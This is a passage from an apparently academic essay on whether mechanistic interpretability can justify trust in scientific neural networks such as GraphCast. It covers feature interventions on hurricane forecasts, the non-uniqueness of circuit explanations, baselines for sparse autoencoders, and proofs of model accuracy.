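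To test whether GraphCast uses its cyclone feature, MacMillan and Ouellette altered it while the network was forecasting Hurricane Ida. They started from the weather at 12:00 UTC on 28 August 2021, as Ida began to intensify rapidly, and ran the network for ten days in six-hour steps. At every step they multiplied the feature's activation in layer 8 by a fixed factor between 0.5 and 1.5 and let the other eight layers respond. They also added back what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so that its errors would not affect the forecast.

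Larger factors produced a storm with faster winds and lower pressure, and smaller factors produced a weaker one. At the largest factor, the storm grew unphysically out of control. At all the others, it kept to roughly the same path and died out over land. The other cyclones tested responded similarly, so there is good evidence that GraphCast uses this feature.

They then checked the altered forecasts against physics. Air has to conserve mass, and the pressure at each height has to support the weight of the air above. Both conditions largely held. A third check applies to cyclones in particular. Air circling the eye tends to fly outwards, and the difference in pressure holds it in:

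g × dZ/dr = v²/r + f × v

Here v is the speed of the wind around the eye, r is the distance from the eye, g is the strength of gravity, and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation at that latitude. Z is the height of a surface on which the pressure is the same everywhere. This surface dips towards the eye, and dZ/dr is its slope.

At a point 50 kilometres from the eye of a storm at 27 degrees north, in the Gulf of Mexico, the surface has to rise by 5.4 metres per kilometre to balance a wind of 50 metres a second, and by 7.7 metres per kilometre to balance a wind of 60. A wind that is 20 per cent faster therefore needs a slope more than 40 per cent steeper, so an edit that raised both by the same percentage would break the balance. In the forecasts with moderate edits, the wind speeds that MacMillan and Ouellette calculated from the slope agreed well with those GraphCast predicted.

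GraphCast could have produced this result without learning the law. In the training record, fast winds around a cyclone nearly always come with steep pressure slopes, so a network that stored typical storms of various strengths and blended between them would also produce balanced storms. MacMillan and Ouellette raise another possibility, that later layers repair the damage done by an edit, in which case the balance is evidence of self-repair and not of a well-formed internal concept. A network that had learned the law should keep the balance even in storms stronger than any in the record. The most extreme edit failed, though increasing a feature by half at 40 successive steps is a harsh test.

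The intervention still gives GraphCast's users a new source of outside evidence. It produces unusual storms that are missing from the archive, and users can check these against some of the conditions that physicists know any such storm must meet. The checks test the forecasts but don't show what rule produced them.

### A part that matters but has no weather in it

GraphCast's mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. In each of six rounds, its designers divided every triangle into four. Nodes from the early rounds have long-range connections that later nodes lack. MacMillan and Ouellette found features that follow this construction and are often unrelated to the weather. They call these features "grid-locked" and leave open whether the features harm the forecasts.

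Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, tested whether GraphCast relies on grid-locked features, which stay at fixed places on the model's mesh. They shifted all the input weather east or west by a fixed angle while leaving the mesh where it was. A feature that tracks storms should move with them, but six features stayed at the same nodes at all five angles tested. They then removed one of the six during two-day forecasts from six different dates. This increased the error in the forecast height at which the pressure is 500 hectopascals, usually between 5 and 6 kilometres up, by 1.5 metres, or 19 per cent. Removing a feature that covers a similar share of the globe made almost no difference. Many of the other grid-locked features mattered less.

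Gu and Last suggest that such features may help to carry information between distant regions, but a preliminary test of that idea showed a negligible effect. Alternatively, because the feature is active at the same nodes regardless of the weather, later layers may have adjusted to it as a constant background, and removing it could disrupt them even if it carried no information. In either case, an analyst who kept only the features with meteorological names would leave out something the forecast depends on.

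Simulations also depend on their grids, as the Arakawa operator illustrates. But the underlying equations don't depend on the grid, so a modeller can run the program on a finer grid to find out how much the grid affects the result. GraphCast's users have no grid-free version of its rule to compare it with.

### Finding out where a forecast will fail

GraphCast tends to make rapidly intensifying cyclones too weak. Gu and Last tried to trace this error to particular features, much as climate modellers traced the excess warming in their model to its clouds. They picked one feature associated with convection and another associated with rotation in the lower atmosphere, and reset each to its normal level for the place and season in forecasts of seven such storms. This reduced the forecast fall in central pressure by a median of 2.5 hectopascals for the convection feature and 3.0 for the rotation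 feature.

As a control, they did the same to features that are active about as often worldwide, and the effect was less than 0.1 hectopascals. This is weaker support than it appears, because the control features were only about 2 per cent as active as the convection features inside the storms, so resetting them changed very little inside the model.

Strengthening the features made the predicted storms deeper and often more accurate. With the best setting for each storm, the error in central pressure fell by a median of 51 per cent for convection and 42 per cent for rotation. But nobody knows the best setting until the storm is over. For Typhoon Haishen, multiplying the convection feature's excess over its normal level by 1.5 halved the error, while multiplying it by 3 more than tripled the error.

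Gu and Last therefore also chose the setting for each storm using only the other six:

| Forecast | Median error in central pressure (hectopascals) |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 6.4 |
| Convection feature strengthened | 7.4 |
| Rotation feature strengthened | 2.5 |
| Average shortfall of the other six storms added | 2.3 |

The last row is a standard statistical correction that doesn't require looking inside the network. Gu and Last point out that the comparison favours this correction because they fitted it only to rapidly intensifying storms. They also note that it changes one number, while their edit changes the whole forecast storm. They measured all the errors against ERA5, whose central pressures for these storms are more than 40 hectopascals too high.

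The rotation feature is promising because the same setting helped in all seven storms. But forecasters can't yet use it to predict an error in advance, as the modeller could for air flowing over a plate. Gu and Last propose to test whether the features' ordinary activity predicts how much correction a storm needs. If it does, forecasters would have a warning of the error before the storm intensifies.

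### Edits that come late in the network

GraphCast still had half its layers to run after each of these edits. An edit near the output is less informative about how a network makes its forecast. Cheon (2026), in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, found a feature in a smaller weather network, SONNY, whose activity peaked during the European heatwave of June 2019. Adding more of it raised the forecast temperature by up to 1.4 degrees on average over Europe, and by over 3 degrees in places. But Cheon made the edit in the network's final block, so it may have done little more than add warmth directly to the output.

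Cheon also describes a "circuit" in which two features in the first layer drive the heatwave feature. The evidence is that their correlations with the heatwave feature are 0.90 and −0.90. Hot weather in Europe could produce both correlations even if neither feature affected the heatwave feature. Ablating the two features would test this directly.

Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, worked on a network that imitates a simulation of fluid flowing past a cylinder. The fluid sheds vortices from alternate sides in a regular rhythm. Networks like this can get the shape of the vortices right and their timing wrong, so Hu and colleagues tried to shift the timing without retraining. They looked for pairs of features that oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart, like a cosine and a sine. If the two have the values A cos θ and A sin θ, then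 rotating the pair by an angle Δ gives

A cos θ cos Δ − A sin θ sin Δ = A cos(θ + Δ)  
A cos θ sin Δ + A sin θ cos Δ = A sin(θ + Δ)

The adding network uses these same identities. The rotation moves the oscillation forward by Δ without changing its strength, A, whereas multiplying the features by a constant would change only the strength.

The target was the network's own forecast shifted by eight frames, about a third of a cycle. Rotating pairs of autoencoder features closed 26 per cent of the gap to this target, measured by average squared error. The same method closed 16 per cent on principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most) and 4 per cent on the raw activations. Multiplying features by constants more than doubled the gap. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned and tested the method on the same run.

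The activations were edited after the network had finished passing information between nodes, so the experiment is evidence that these features carry the timing of the vortices to the output. It does not show how the network works out when the next vortex will form, so being able to adjust the timing gives no new reason to trust the forecast.

### Systems whose laws are known

Simulated fluids are easier to study than weather because the correct equations are known exactly. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) examined Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer trained on simulations of 19 kinds of physical system. They chose one of the simplest systems in its training data, a shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and roll up into vortices.

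Their autoencoder, trained on the middle of the network, has 22,528 features. To decide which to look at, they ranked the features by how closely each feature's total activity followed the flow's enstrophy, which is the square of the local spin added up over the whole fluid. The top feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy over one simulation. The researchers then shuffled the enstrophy record 100 times to see how strong a correlation could arise by chance, and set the significance threshold at 0.30. About a tenth of the features passed.

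Rosenfeld and Sonnewald conclude that if so many features correlate with enstrophy, the correlation does little to identify the ones that matter. Enstrophy and many other quantities change smoothly during a run, and two smooth curves often correlate by accident. Shuffling removes that smoothness, so the threshold may also be too low.

The features' roles were not stable either. Early on, the same ten features picked out similar regions in two simulations with different settings, but the resemblance faded later in the runs. In a third simulation, even the highest-ranked features formed no coherent pattern. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald say their method may be at fault, since they used one layer and one autoencoder. On present evidence, though, these features have a less fixed meaning than GraphCast's cyclone feature, and a far less fixed one than a variable in an equation.

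Walrus's forecasts also depart systematically from the equations. After a single step, the error is too small to see. But when the researchers calculated the flow's energy in swirls of each size, their main example had too little in medium-sized swirls and too much in small ones. The Navier–Stokes equations determine how energy moves between sizes, so this is evidence that Walrus has not learned them accurately. This evidence came from comparing outputs with the original simulation. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald also looked for a relationship between such errors and the features, but say it "remains unclear".

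They did not alter any features, so their results do not establish which ones Walrus uses. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2025) had already altered Walrus's activations by adding steering vectors, which are patterns that push a network's output in a chosen direction. Such experiments can be evidence that a model uses a feature. They would be evidence of a law only if they showed that changing one quantity changes the others by the amounts the equations require.

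*Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (2026) comes closer to testing this by examining a version of Aurora that forecasts air quality. The model's ozone forecasts respond to reactive nitrogen roughly as they should, but the network does not enforce the chemical constraints built into a process-based model. Some of its features control the chemical forecast without corresponding to any single atmospheric process. A user who knows the chemistry therefore has reason in advance to distrust the forecasts wherever those constraints matter.

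Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish understanding a model's structure from connecting that structure to scientific knowledge. For a network that speeds up an existing simulation, they think the connection is crucial but a detailed understanding of the structure is not. The original simulation supplies much of the scientific knowledge, and users can test the network in limiting cases to learn where it stops working.

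The Walrus case supports their view, since the comparison with a simulation revealed the model's clearest fault. GraphCast is harder to check. Its users can compare its forecasts with past weather, but they have no reference known to be right for a storm stronger than any on record or for a much warmer climate. None of these studies tests whether the features it found play the same roles in such a climate.

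To judge GraphCast there, users would need to know how it relates one quantity to another. Thompson and colleagues could find evidence against a convection formula because it linked convection to instability, and they could observe both. A feature that is active over hurricanes does not by itself show how GraphCast relates hurricanes to other quantities, so users do not yet have a claim that new observations could contradict.

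## Would two investigators recover the same mechanism?

Suppose a team extracted from GraphCast a rule relating hurricanes to other quantities. Before testing it, meteorologists would want to know whether a second team studying the same network would have found the same rule. This question doesn't arise for the pendulum simulation, because the program implements Newton's laws, which were published long before it was written, and everyone who reads the code finds the same sine term.

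In one sense a network is just as definite, because anyone with a copy of the pendulum network can read the same 8,642 numbers. But two people may give different descriptions of what those numbers compute. A modeller starts with a short description, the theory, and writes the code from it, whereas an interpretability researcher starts with the network and looks for a short description that fits, and more than one may fit.

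### Two explanations of one tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check each candidate explanation. The networks compute Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. The main example is XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two layers of three neurons each between its inputs and its output. An explanation has to specify which logic gates (AND, OR and so on) the network uses and which neurons act as those gates.

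One way to find such an explanation is to look first for a circuit that gives the right answers by itself, then for gates that match the activations of its neurons. In a circuit from the paper's appendix, two first-layer neurons, here called P and Q, are both most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one input is 1, and least active when both are 1. To treat a neuron as a gate, an investigator chooses a cut-off and counts any activation above it as 1. Suppose Ana sets the cut-off at −0.003 for P and 0.693 for Q, while Ben sets it at 0.321 for P and 0.230 for Q.

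| Inputs | Activation of P and of Q | Ana's values for P, Q | Ben's values for P, Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | high | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| one 0, one 1 | middle | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | low | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Ana concludes that P is a NAND gate, which gives 1 unless both inputs are 1, and that Q is a NOR gate, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 0. Ben concludes that P is the NOR gate and Q the NAND gate. They agree that the rest of the circuit outputs 1 when NAND gives 1 and NOR gives 0, which is correct in every row. Both accounts pass the test, but they disagree about what P does. Another 22 interpretations of the circuit also pass.

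Ana and Ben could try to settle their disagreement by intervening on the network. Méloux and colleagues ran interchange interventions on the whole of this network for 56 formulas that compute XOR. Four formulas matched the network perfectly, in 12 placements, and every placement supports Ben's view that Q detects two 1s. But the formulas also need a neuron that carries "at least one input is 1", and either P or a neuron outside Ana and Ben's circuit can fill that role. For the simplest formula, overwriting either neuron alone changes the output exactly as the formula predicts.

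In another XOR network, the researchers found 85 circuits that work perfectly, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each. They tried only two algorithms on that network, and both passed the interventions, in 159 placements. So the tests did not identify a single circuit, set of gates, algorithm or location.

The disagreement is narrower than these counts make it look. All four formulas that passed in Ana and Ben's network amount to "at least one input is 1, but not both", and two of them just repeat a step. An investigator who allowed P three values instead of two could say that P tracks how many inputs are 1, as does Q, which would resolve Ana and Ben's disagreement. Méloux and colleagues deliberately fixed the vocabulary so that the conflict could not be attributed to different levels of description. But a better vocabulary would not settle which neurons carry a step when two of them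 do so equally well.

As the researchers widened the networks' layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. It fell when a network had to compute several functions at once, though only up to four. The researchers acknowledge that the problem might disappear in large networks, but think anyone who expects this should show why.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found something similar in three language models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. One question refers indirectly to *The Lion King*, and reaching the right answer, Scar, requires identifying Simba. When Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons into it from a question whose answer is Simba, the models usually answered "Simba". He repeated this with other two-step questions and tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each.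 Among the questions where copying all 12 changed which answer the model preferred, two subsets with no neuron in common could each produce the change in 3 of 10 cases in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third. This was rarer when the model was confident of its original answer, although Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the results.

### The same analysis with different settings

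Investigators can't list every explanation of a large network, so they run a program that searches for a circuit, and they have to choose its settings. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked how much that choice matters. He studied one small language model, GPT-2 small, on one task, completing sentences like "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to" with the right name. The model has 32,491 connections between components, and the program keeps the ones that seem to matter most. The settings include how to score a connection, how to remove it and how to measure the effect of removing it.

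Mahale took every option from published software and planned 18,480 combinations. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840. More than half of those yielded no circuit that met the standard he had set in advance, so he ended up with 7,561 circuits. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about its size and whether the early, middle or late layers dominate. A company might file this kind of statement under the European Union's AI Act.

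His main measure is the chance that two settings, picked at random, give different statements:

F = 1 − (sum of n(n − 1) over all statements) / N(N − 1)

Here N is the number of settings and n is the number that give a particular statement. If six of ten settings gave one statement and the other four gave another, F would be 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 53 per cent, so F can be high even when most settings agree. Mahale found an F of 73.2 per cent. The most common statement, from 41 per cent of the settings, was that early layers dominate and the circuit is large. The next most common, from 28 per cent, was that late layers dominate and the circuit is small.

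Circuit size accounts for much of the disagreement. When Mahale dropped size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the share of pairs that disagreed fell to 27.1 per cent. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed in 38.2 per cent of pairs, so the program does find something real. The 27.1 per cent is an average across sizes. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections all yielded the same statement, while at each smaller size between 34 and 58 per cent of pairs disagreed.

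In the median pair, only 4 per cent of the connections found in either circuit were in both. This is weak evidence that analysts would contradict each other, because circuits of different sizes can have a low overlap even when one contains the other. A circuit of 10 connections inside one of 10,000 has an overlap of 0.1 per cent, and by Mahale's counts about four in five pairs compare circuits of different sizes. The disagreement about layers between circuits of equal size is much better evidence.

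Comparing circuits by their connections can mislead, because two circuits with different connections may do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked specialised, but connections that the search program had found only with rare words also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared achieved at least 99 per cent of their performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search program returns one of many interchangeable circuits.

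Mahale replies that his circuits were not interchangeable. Two circuits were typically right equally often but on different examples, and they agreed hardly more than they would by chance. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the circuits' accuracy rose with size from 51 to 95 per cent. Many of the small ones barely did the task, and circuits that perform near chance can't be expected to agree. The two studies may describe different situations, one in which every circuit works and one in which many don't.

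Better statistics would help with some of this. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) calculated exactly how much each connection in GPT-2 small matters for individual sentences, and found that this varies a great deal between sentences of the same kind. The circuit an investigator finds therefore depends on which sentences are in the sample. They recommend repeating every analysis on resampled data and reporting how much the circuit changes. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes a way to guarantee that a circuit stays the same under limited changes to the data.

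### Claims that investigators can settle

Investigators who can't agree on a single circuit may still agree on a weaker claim, such as how many components a task requires. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the same model as Mahale, GPT-2 small, and the same kind of sentence. They found that no single attention head (a component that moves information between words) and no pair of heads can carry the answer from one sentence to another at a set success rate, but that some set of three can. This finding doesn't depend on which circuit a search program returns.

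They also worked out how much testing such a claim needs. If α is the acceptable risk of asserting something false, the average number of trials is at least

log(1/α) / D

where D measures how much information each trial gives, on average, to distinguish the real network from the most similar one in which the claim is false. With α at 5 per cent and D at 0.01, that comes to about 300 trials. If D is zero, no number of trials will do. He and colleagues give an example in which a network with feedback loops and one without them produce identical outputs, so tests of the outputs can never tell them apart. Recording a single unit inside gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. In seven larger language models, they managed to certify 220 of the 223 claims about circuits that they tested.

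That is good evidence that a finite experiment can establish facts about a mechanism. But a forecaster who wants to rely on a network in new conditions needs to know what rule the three heads follow, not just that they carry the answer.

### Features that survive a random baseline

The studies of GraphCast all depended on features from sparse autoencoders, so it matters whether those features come from the network or from the autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested autoencoders on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known feature directions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four popular designs each reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered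 43 per cent. Two investigators who chose different designs would have found rather different features.

They then compared normal autoencoders on real language models with handicapped ones, in which each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point. These are typical scores, where 1 is best:

| Test | Normal autoencoder | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
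| Describing features in words | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

"Near random" slightly overstates how random the directions were, because each could still move by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room to learn something. With directions fixed, the score for changing facts dropped to around 0.6 and reconstruction to 0.58. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on autoencoders, which seems right. A feature may be genuine, but a good score on these tests is weak evidence of that.

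Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. They had another language model describe each feature and then checked how well the description predicted when the feature would be active. Features from randomised models often scored about as well as those from trained ones, especially in larger models. The scores did not reflect that features in later layers of a trained model respond to a wider variety of words, whereas those in a randomised model stay tied to one word or a few. Measuring this kind of variety would also strengthen the comparison between GraphCast and its untrained copy.

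Even interventions need the right control. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a model answered questions about capital cities, and its preference for the right answer fell by 27 per cent. Zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But when Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals, the answers didn't change. The neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs whatever the question is, as GraphCast's grid-locked features may do. An investigator who ran only the zeroing tests might well report that the 12 neurons store the capitals.

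### Does it matter if explanations differ?

Science has always used several explanations of the same thing, because people want them for different purposes. A doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis needs less detail than an engineer looking for a fault. This doesn't answer Méloux and colleagues, though, because they compared only explanations with the same purpose and level of detail. They take more seriously the argument that an explanation is good enough if people can use it to predict and control the network, whether or not it is the only one.

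Whether such a disagreement matters to someone relying on the network depends on what the rival explanations imply. Ana and Ben disagree about which neuron does what, but on both accounts the network computes XOR correctly for every input, so its user can ignore their dispute. The disagreement would matter if two analysts studied the pendulum network and one reported the sine while the other reported the polynomial. Both accounts would fit the training swings, but only the sine would be a reason to trust the network at the top of the circle. So investigators need to agree only on whatever affects the adequacy claim. If they disagree about that, the user lacks the warrant that the analysis was supposed to provide.

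Investigators could demand that different methods give the same answer. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, take this idea from the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote of simplified models that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". They add that methods can agree and all be wrong, so each method must first pass a test of its own by giving similar explanations for similar networks and different explanations for different ones. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network, often fail this test because they can look much the same for a trained network and an untrained one. Schuster and Boge concede that nobody yet knows how strongly passing both tests correlates with being correct.

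Agreement between methods is also weak evidence if they make the same mistakes, and many circuit-finding programs are variations on a single technique. It is stronger evidence when the methods are very different. For example, Fourier analysis and ablations identified the same frequencies in the network that learned to add.

When explanations still conflict, some may simply be better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start from a real case in which two teams published explanations of the same network that can't both be right. They collect a list of virtues from the philosophy of science and pick out three as the most important for choosing between valid explanations. A good explanation is simple, it is fruitful (it predicts results that nobody had when they proposed it), and it is hard to vary. They define the last of these with the score

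log(accuracy) − complexity

An explanation is hard to vary if every small change to it lowers this score. Ana's and Ben's accounts are equally accurate and equally complex, so they get the same score. The account on which P and Q both track the number of 1s might score higher, since it describes two neurons at once. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that simplicity can mean few parts, a short description or a short program, and that explanations may rank differently under each.

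A simple explanation can also be wrong. The clock formula closely fitted the scores of a network that used the pizza algorithm. The method Ayonrinde and Jaburi find most promising turns an explanation into a proof of a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A better explanation should give a shorter proof or a higher bound. Nobody yet knows how to get useful bounds this way for much larger networks.

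### Do rival climate models put simulation in the same position?

Theory doesn't always single out one model either. Méloux and colleagues mention a mild case from physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics. These describe motion in different terms but always make the same predictions, so an engineer can use whichever is convenient. Climate models are more like the sine and the polynomial. Several can match the same temperature record with different cloud formulas and then predict different amounts of warming in the conditions people most want to know about.

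Simulation has a version of this problem too, but it concerns the adequacy claim. Climate modellers are unsure which cloud formula is right about the world, but anyone can read a model's code to see which formula it contains. With a network, investigators may disagree about the implementation claim as well. The disagreement between climate models is also more limited, because they share the physics of moving air and differ mainly in the parts it doesn't settle.

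This advantage has limits. If Lenhard and Winsberg are right about how entangled a climate model's parts are, two teams asking why a particular model warms so much might give different answers, as might two teams studying a network. But if they suspected the model's convection formula, they could at least look up the formula's assumptions and check them against the weather, as Thompson and colleagues did in 1979. Two teams that disagreed about how GraphCast handles convection would first have to agree on what it assumes.

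## Does partial understanding reduce opacity or only move it?

Two teams might agree on how GraphCast handles convection without understanding the rest of the network. GraphCast's users would know something new, but it isn't obvious that they would have more reason to trust a forecast. They might only have exchanged one thing they don't understand for another, such as the software used to find the convection rule or the training that produced it.

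Humphreys defines a process as opaque to anyone who doesn't know all of its relevant elements. A partly explained network therefore counts as opaque, just like one that nobody has looked inside, so we can't use the definition to judge how much a partial explanation helps. To do that, we need to separate the things a person can fail to know about a model.

### Algorithm, code and run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three things people can know about a program: which algorithm it carries out, how its code carries out that algorithm, and what happened when it ran on a particular machine with particular data. She argues that people can know any one of these without the others. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, for example, knew which model they wanted to compute, but found previously unknown coding errors when they compared results from two standard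 software packages. Even if the code is perfect, cosmic rays can flip bits in the hardware of a telescope carried by a balloon and corrupt its data.

The user of a neural network is in nearly the opposite position to those cosmologists. The code is short and he can read every weight, but he doesn't know what algorithm the weights implement. Researchers can also learn the algorithm before they learn how the weights carry it out. Nanda and colleagues identified the trigonometry in the adding network in 2023, but Yip and colleagues didn't explain how the units in a closely related network perform the central step until 2024.

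Creel's example of learning about a run comes from Google, where researchers generated the images that a network most strongly associated with the label "dumbbell" and found that they showed dumbbells with arms attached. The images suggested that few of the training photographs showed a dumbbell without someone lifting it, but they didn't show which units to alter. Creel notes that researchers usually deal with such faults by retraining the network on better examples.

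The philosopher Florian Boge makes a different distinction, between how a network learns and what it has learned. Physicists can investigate what a network has learned by removing one quantity, such as a particle's mass, from their data and checking whether the network can still identify the particle. They don't need to know how the weights changed during training. Other researchers have used artificial patterns of dots to study how layers change during training, but these patterns can't reveal anything about particles.

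Søgaard similarly distinguishes not knowing why a network gives a certain output for a certain input from not knowing how its training data led to its parameters. A decision tree with millions of rules is opaque only in the first way, because anyone can calculate a single rule from the data. Mechanistic interpretability tends to produce the reverse, an algorithm that people can follow but whose origin they can't explain.

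### Where the opacity might go

A sceptic could name five places where opacity might end up after a partial explanation: what the explanation leaves out, the interpreting tool, the analyst's choices, the training process, and the link between the model and the world.

The most obvious place for opacity to move is the residual, the part of the model that an explanation leaves out. The residual can include parts that the output depends on, such as GraphCast's grid-locked features. But researchers can sometimes show that a residual does nothing useful. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except five frequencies from the adding network's scores, its answers improved. They could check this on every possible sum, but no one can check a weather model on every possible input. A residual that is harmless in every past forecast might still matter in a warmer climate.

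The interpreting tool is often a trained network too. The autoencoder that MacMillan and Ouellette used on GraphCast has more than four million weights, none of them derived from theory. Creel discusses a simpler tool called LIME, which explains one of a classifier's decisions by fitting a small linear model to its behaviour on similar inputs. A doctor might learn that a diagnosis of flu depended on sneezing, a headache and the absence of fatigue. The classifier does not contain this linear model, and Creel calls the result an "ersatz explanation". She still thinks it helps, because a doctor can notice an absurd reason, such as a toe injury counting towards a diagnosis of short-sightedness.

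A better reply is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Someone who doesn't know how a computer factorised 8,633 can confirm the result by multiplying 89 by 97. Similarly, researchers can test a proposed feature by intervening on the network, and the test doesn't depend on how the autoencoder found the feature.

The same reply answers much of the worry about analysts' choices. Different settings can lead to different circuits. As Méloux and colleagues point out, the approach also assumes that a simpler algorithm can explain the network's behaviour and that a small part of the network carries out that algorithm. But if somebody can check the conclusion independently, a bad choice wastes the analyst's time without misleading the user.

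The opacity of training is harder to dismiss. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, interpretability researchers have mostly described the mechanisms that networks learn and have done less to explain how and why those mechanisms form. Tracing a network's behaviour back to training examples is also unreliable. Søgaard points out that two identical copies of an untrained network will be influenced by different examples if they are trained on the same data in a different order. Someone who relies on one finished network can perhaps ignore how it was trained, just as the reader of a proof needn't know how the mathematician thought of it. But weather centres retrain their models, and an explanation of last year's network may not fit this year's.

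Even a complete account of a network does not settle the adequacy claim, which concerns the network's link to the world. Beisbart discusses Sullivan's view that scientists don't need a simple or transparent model to understand a phenomenon. If Sullivan is right, that link has always been the main uncertainty.

So interpretability adds new sources of doubt in only two of the five places, the tool and the analyst's choices, and only where the conclusion depends on trusting them. People already didn't understand the training process or the link to the world before anyone looked inside the network. The residual is what remains of the original problem, and whether the explanation has achieved anything depends largely on how much damage the residual could do.

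### What an explanation has to rule out

This suggests a test. Partial understanding reduces opacity if it narrows what the model could do, given what people already know about it.

The pendulum network's scores are compatible with many kinds of behaviour beyond 88 degrees. It might follow the sine, the polynomial, or neither. An analyst who rules out some of these possibilities has reduced the opacity, even if most of the network's parameters remain unexplained. But even a correct report that a certain unit is active whenever the rod swings left does not help the user if it is compatible with every forecast the network might make.

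For most networks, nobody can say how much an explanation has ruled out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured this for a very small transformer by turning explanations of the network into proofs that its accuracy is at least a certain figure. These proofs cover all inputs at once, while earlier formal verification mostly proved that small changes to a particular input don't change a network's answer.

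### Finding the largest of four numbers

The network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible sequences, about 16.8 million. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, each on 384,000 sequences, and the copies averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy.

Researchers worked out the algorithm on one copy of the network and confirmed that it held in the others. The network has a single attention head, which takes a weighted average of information from the four positions. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller integer, then raises the scores of the numbers it attends to. If the sequence is 5, 9, 40 and 12, nearly all the weight goes to 40, and the network outputs 40.

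Near ties, such as 21, 20, 20 and 20, are harder. The 21 gets 3.44 times as much weight as each 20, so it has 53 per cent of the total and the three 20s share 47 per cent. Full attention to a number raises its score by about 21.7 points relative to the others, on average, so 21 scores about 11.6 and 20 about 10.1. The right answer wins by 1.5 points, compared with about 13 if the 21 were a 22.

The rest of the network also affects the scores, but the explanation treats its effects as unimportant. In an ordinary experiment, researchers would test that assumption by ablation. A proof has to cover every case, so Gross and colleagues set the unexplained parts to whatever values would do the most harm. If the right answer still scores highest, it must also score highest in the real network.

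They devised 102 proof strategies. These are the results for three of them, averaged over the 151 copies:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | about 2⁴⁷ | about 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.31% | about 2²⁵ | about 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | about 2²¹ | about 2¹³ |

The last column measures how much of the network a proof treats as a black box. It counts the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully if the proof's assumptions about the network's structure are correct.

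Brute force means running the network on every sequence, without using any understanding of how it works. A black box could give any score to each of 64 answers for each of 2²⁴ sequences, so it has 2³⁰ unexplained dimensions.

The cubic proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average, so several different wrong numbers can't do more harm than the worst of them would do alone. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different values, namely the largest number, the last number, and one other. The number of such combinations scales with the cube of 64, hence the proof's name. The proof also assumes the numbers come in the least favourable order, so its guarantee is lower than the true accuracy. It uses five tables with 12,800 entries in total, close to 2¹⁴.

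The sub-cubic proof relies on the full explanation. Since attention depends mainly on a number's size, the proof can group all sufficiently small numbers and use the worst case for the group. But it counts every input in which another number is too close to the largest as an error. If "too close" meant within five, this rule alone would lower the guaranteed accuracy to about 72 per cent.

### Did the explanation narrow anything?

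Partial understanding did reduce opacity by the proposed test, because the cubic proof's guarantee of 95 per cent accuracy would rule out an accuracy of 90 per cent. But brute force narrows the possibilities further without any understanding, so for a network this small the explanation only saves work.

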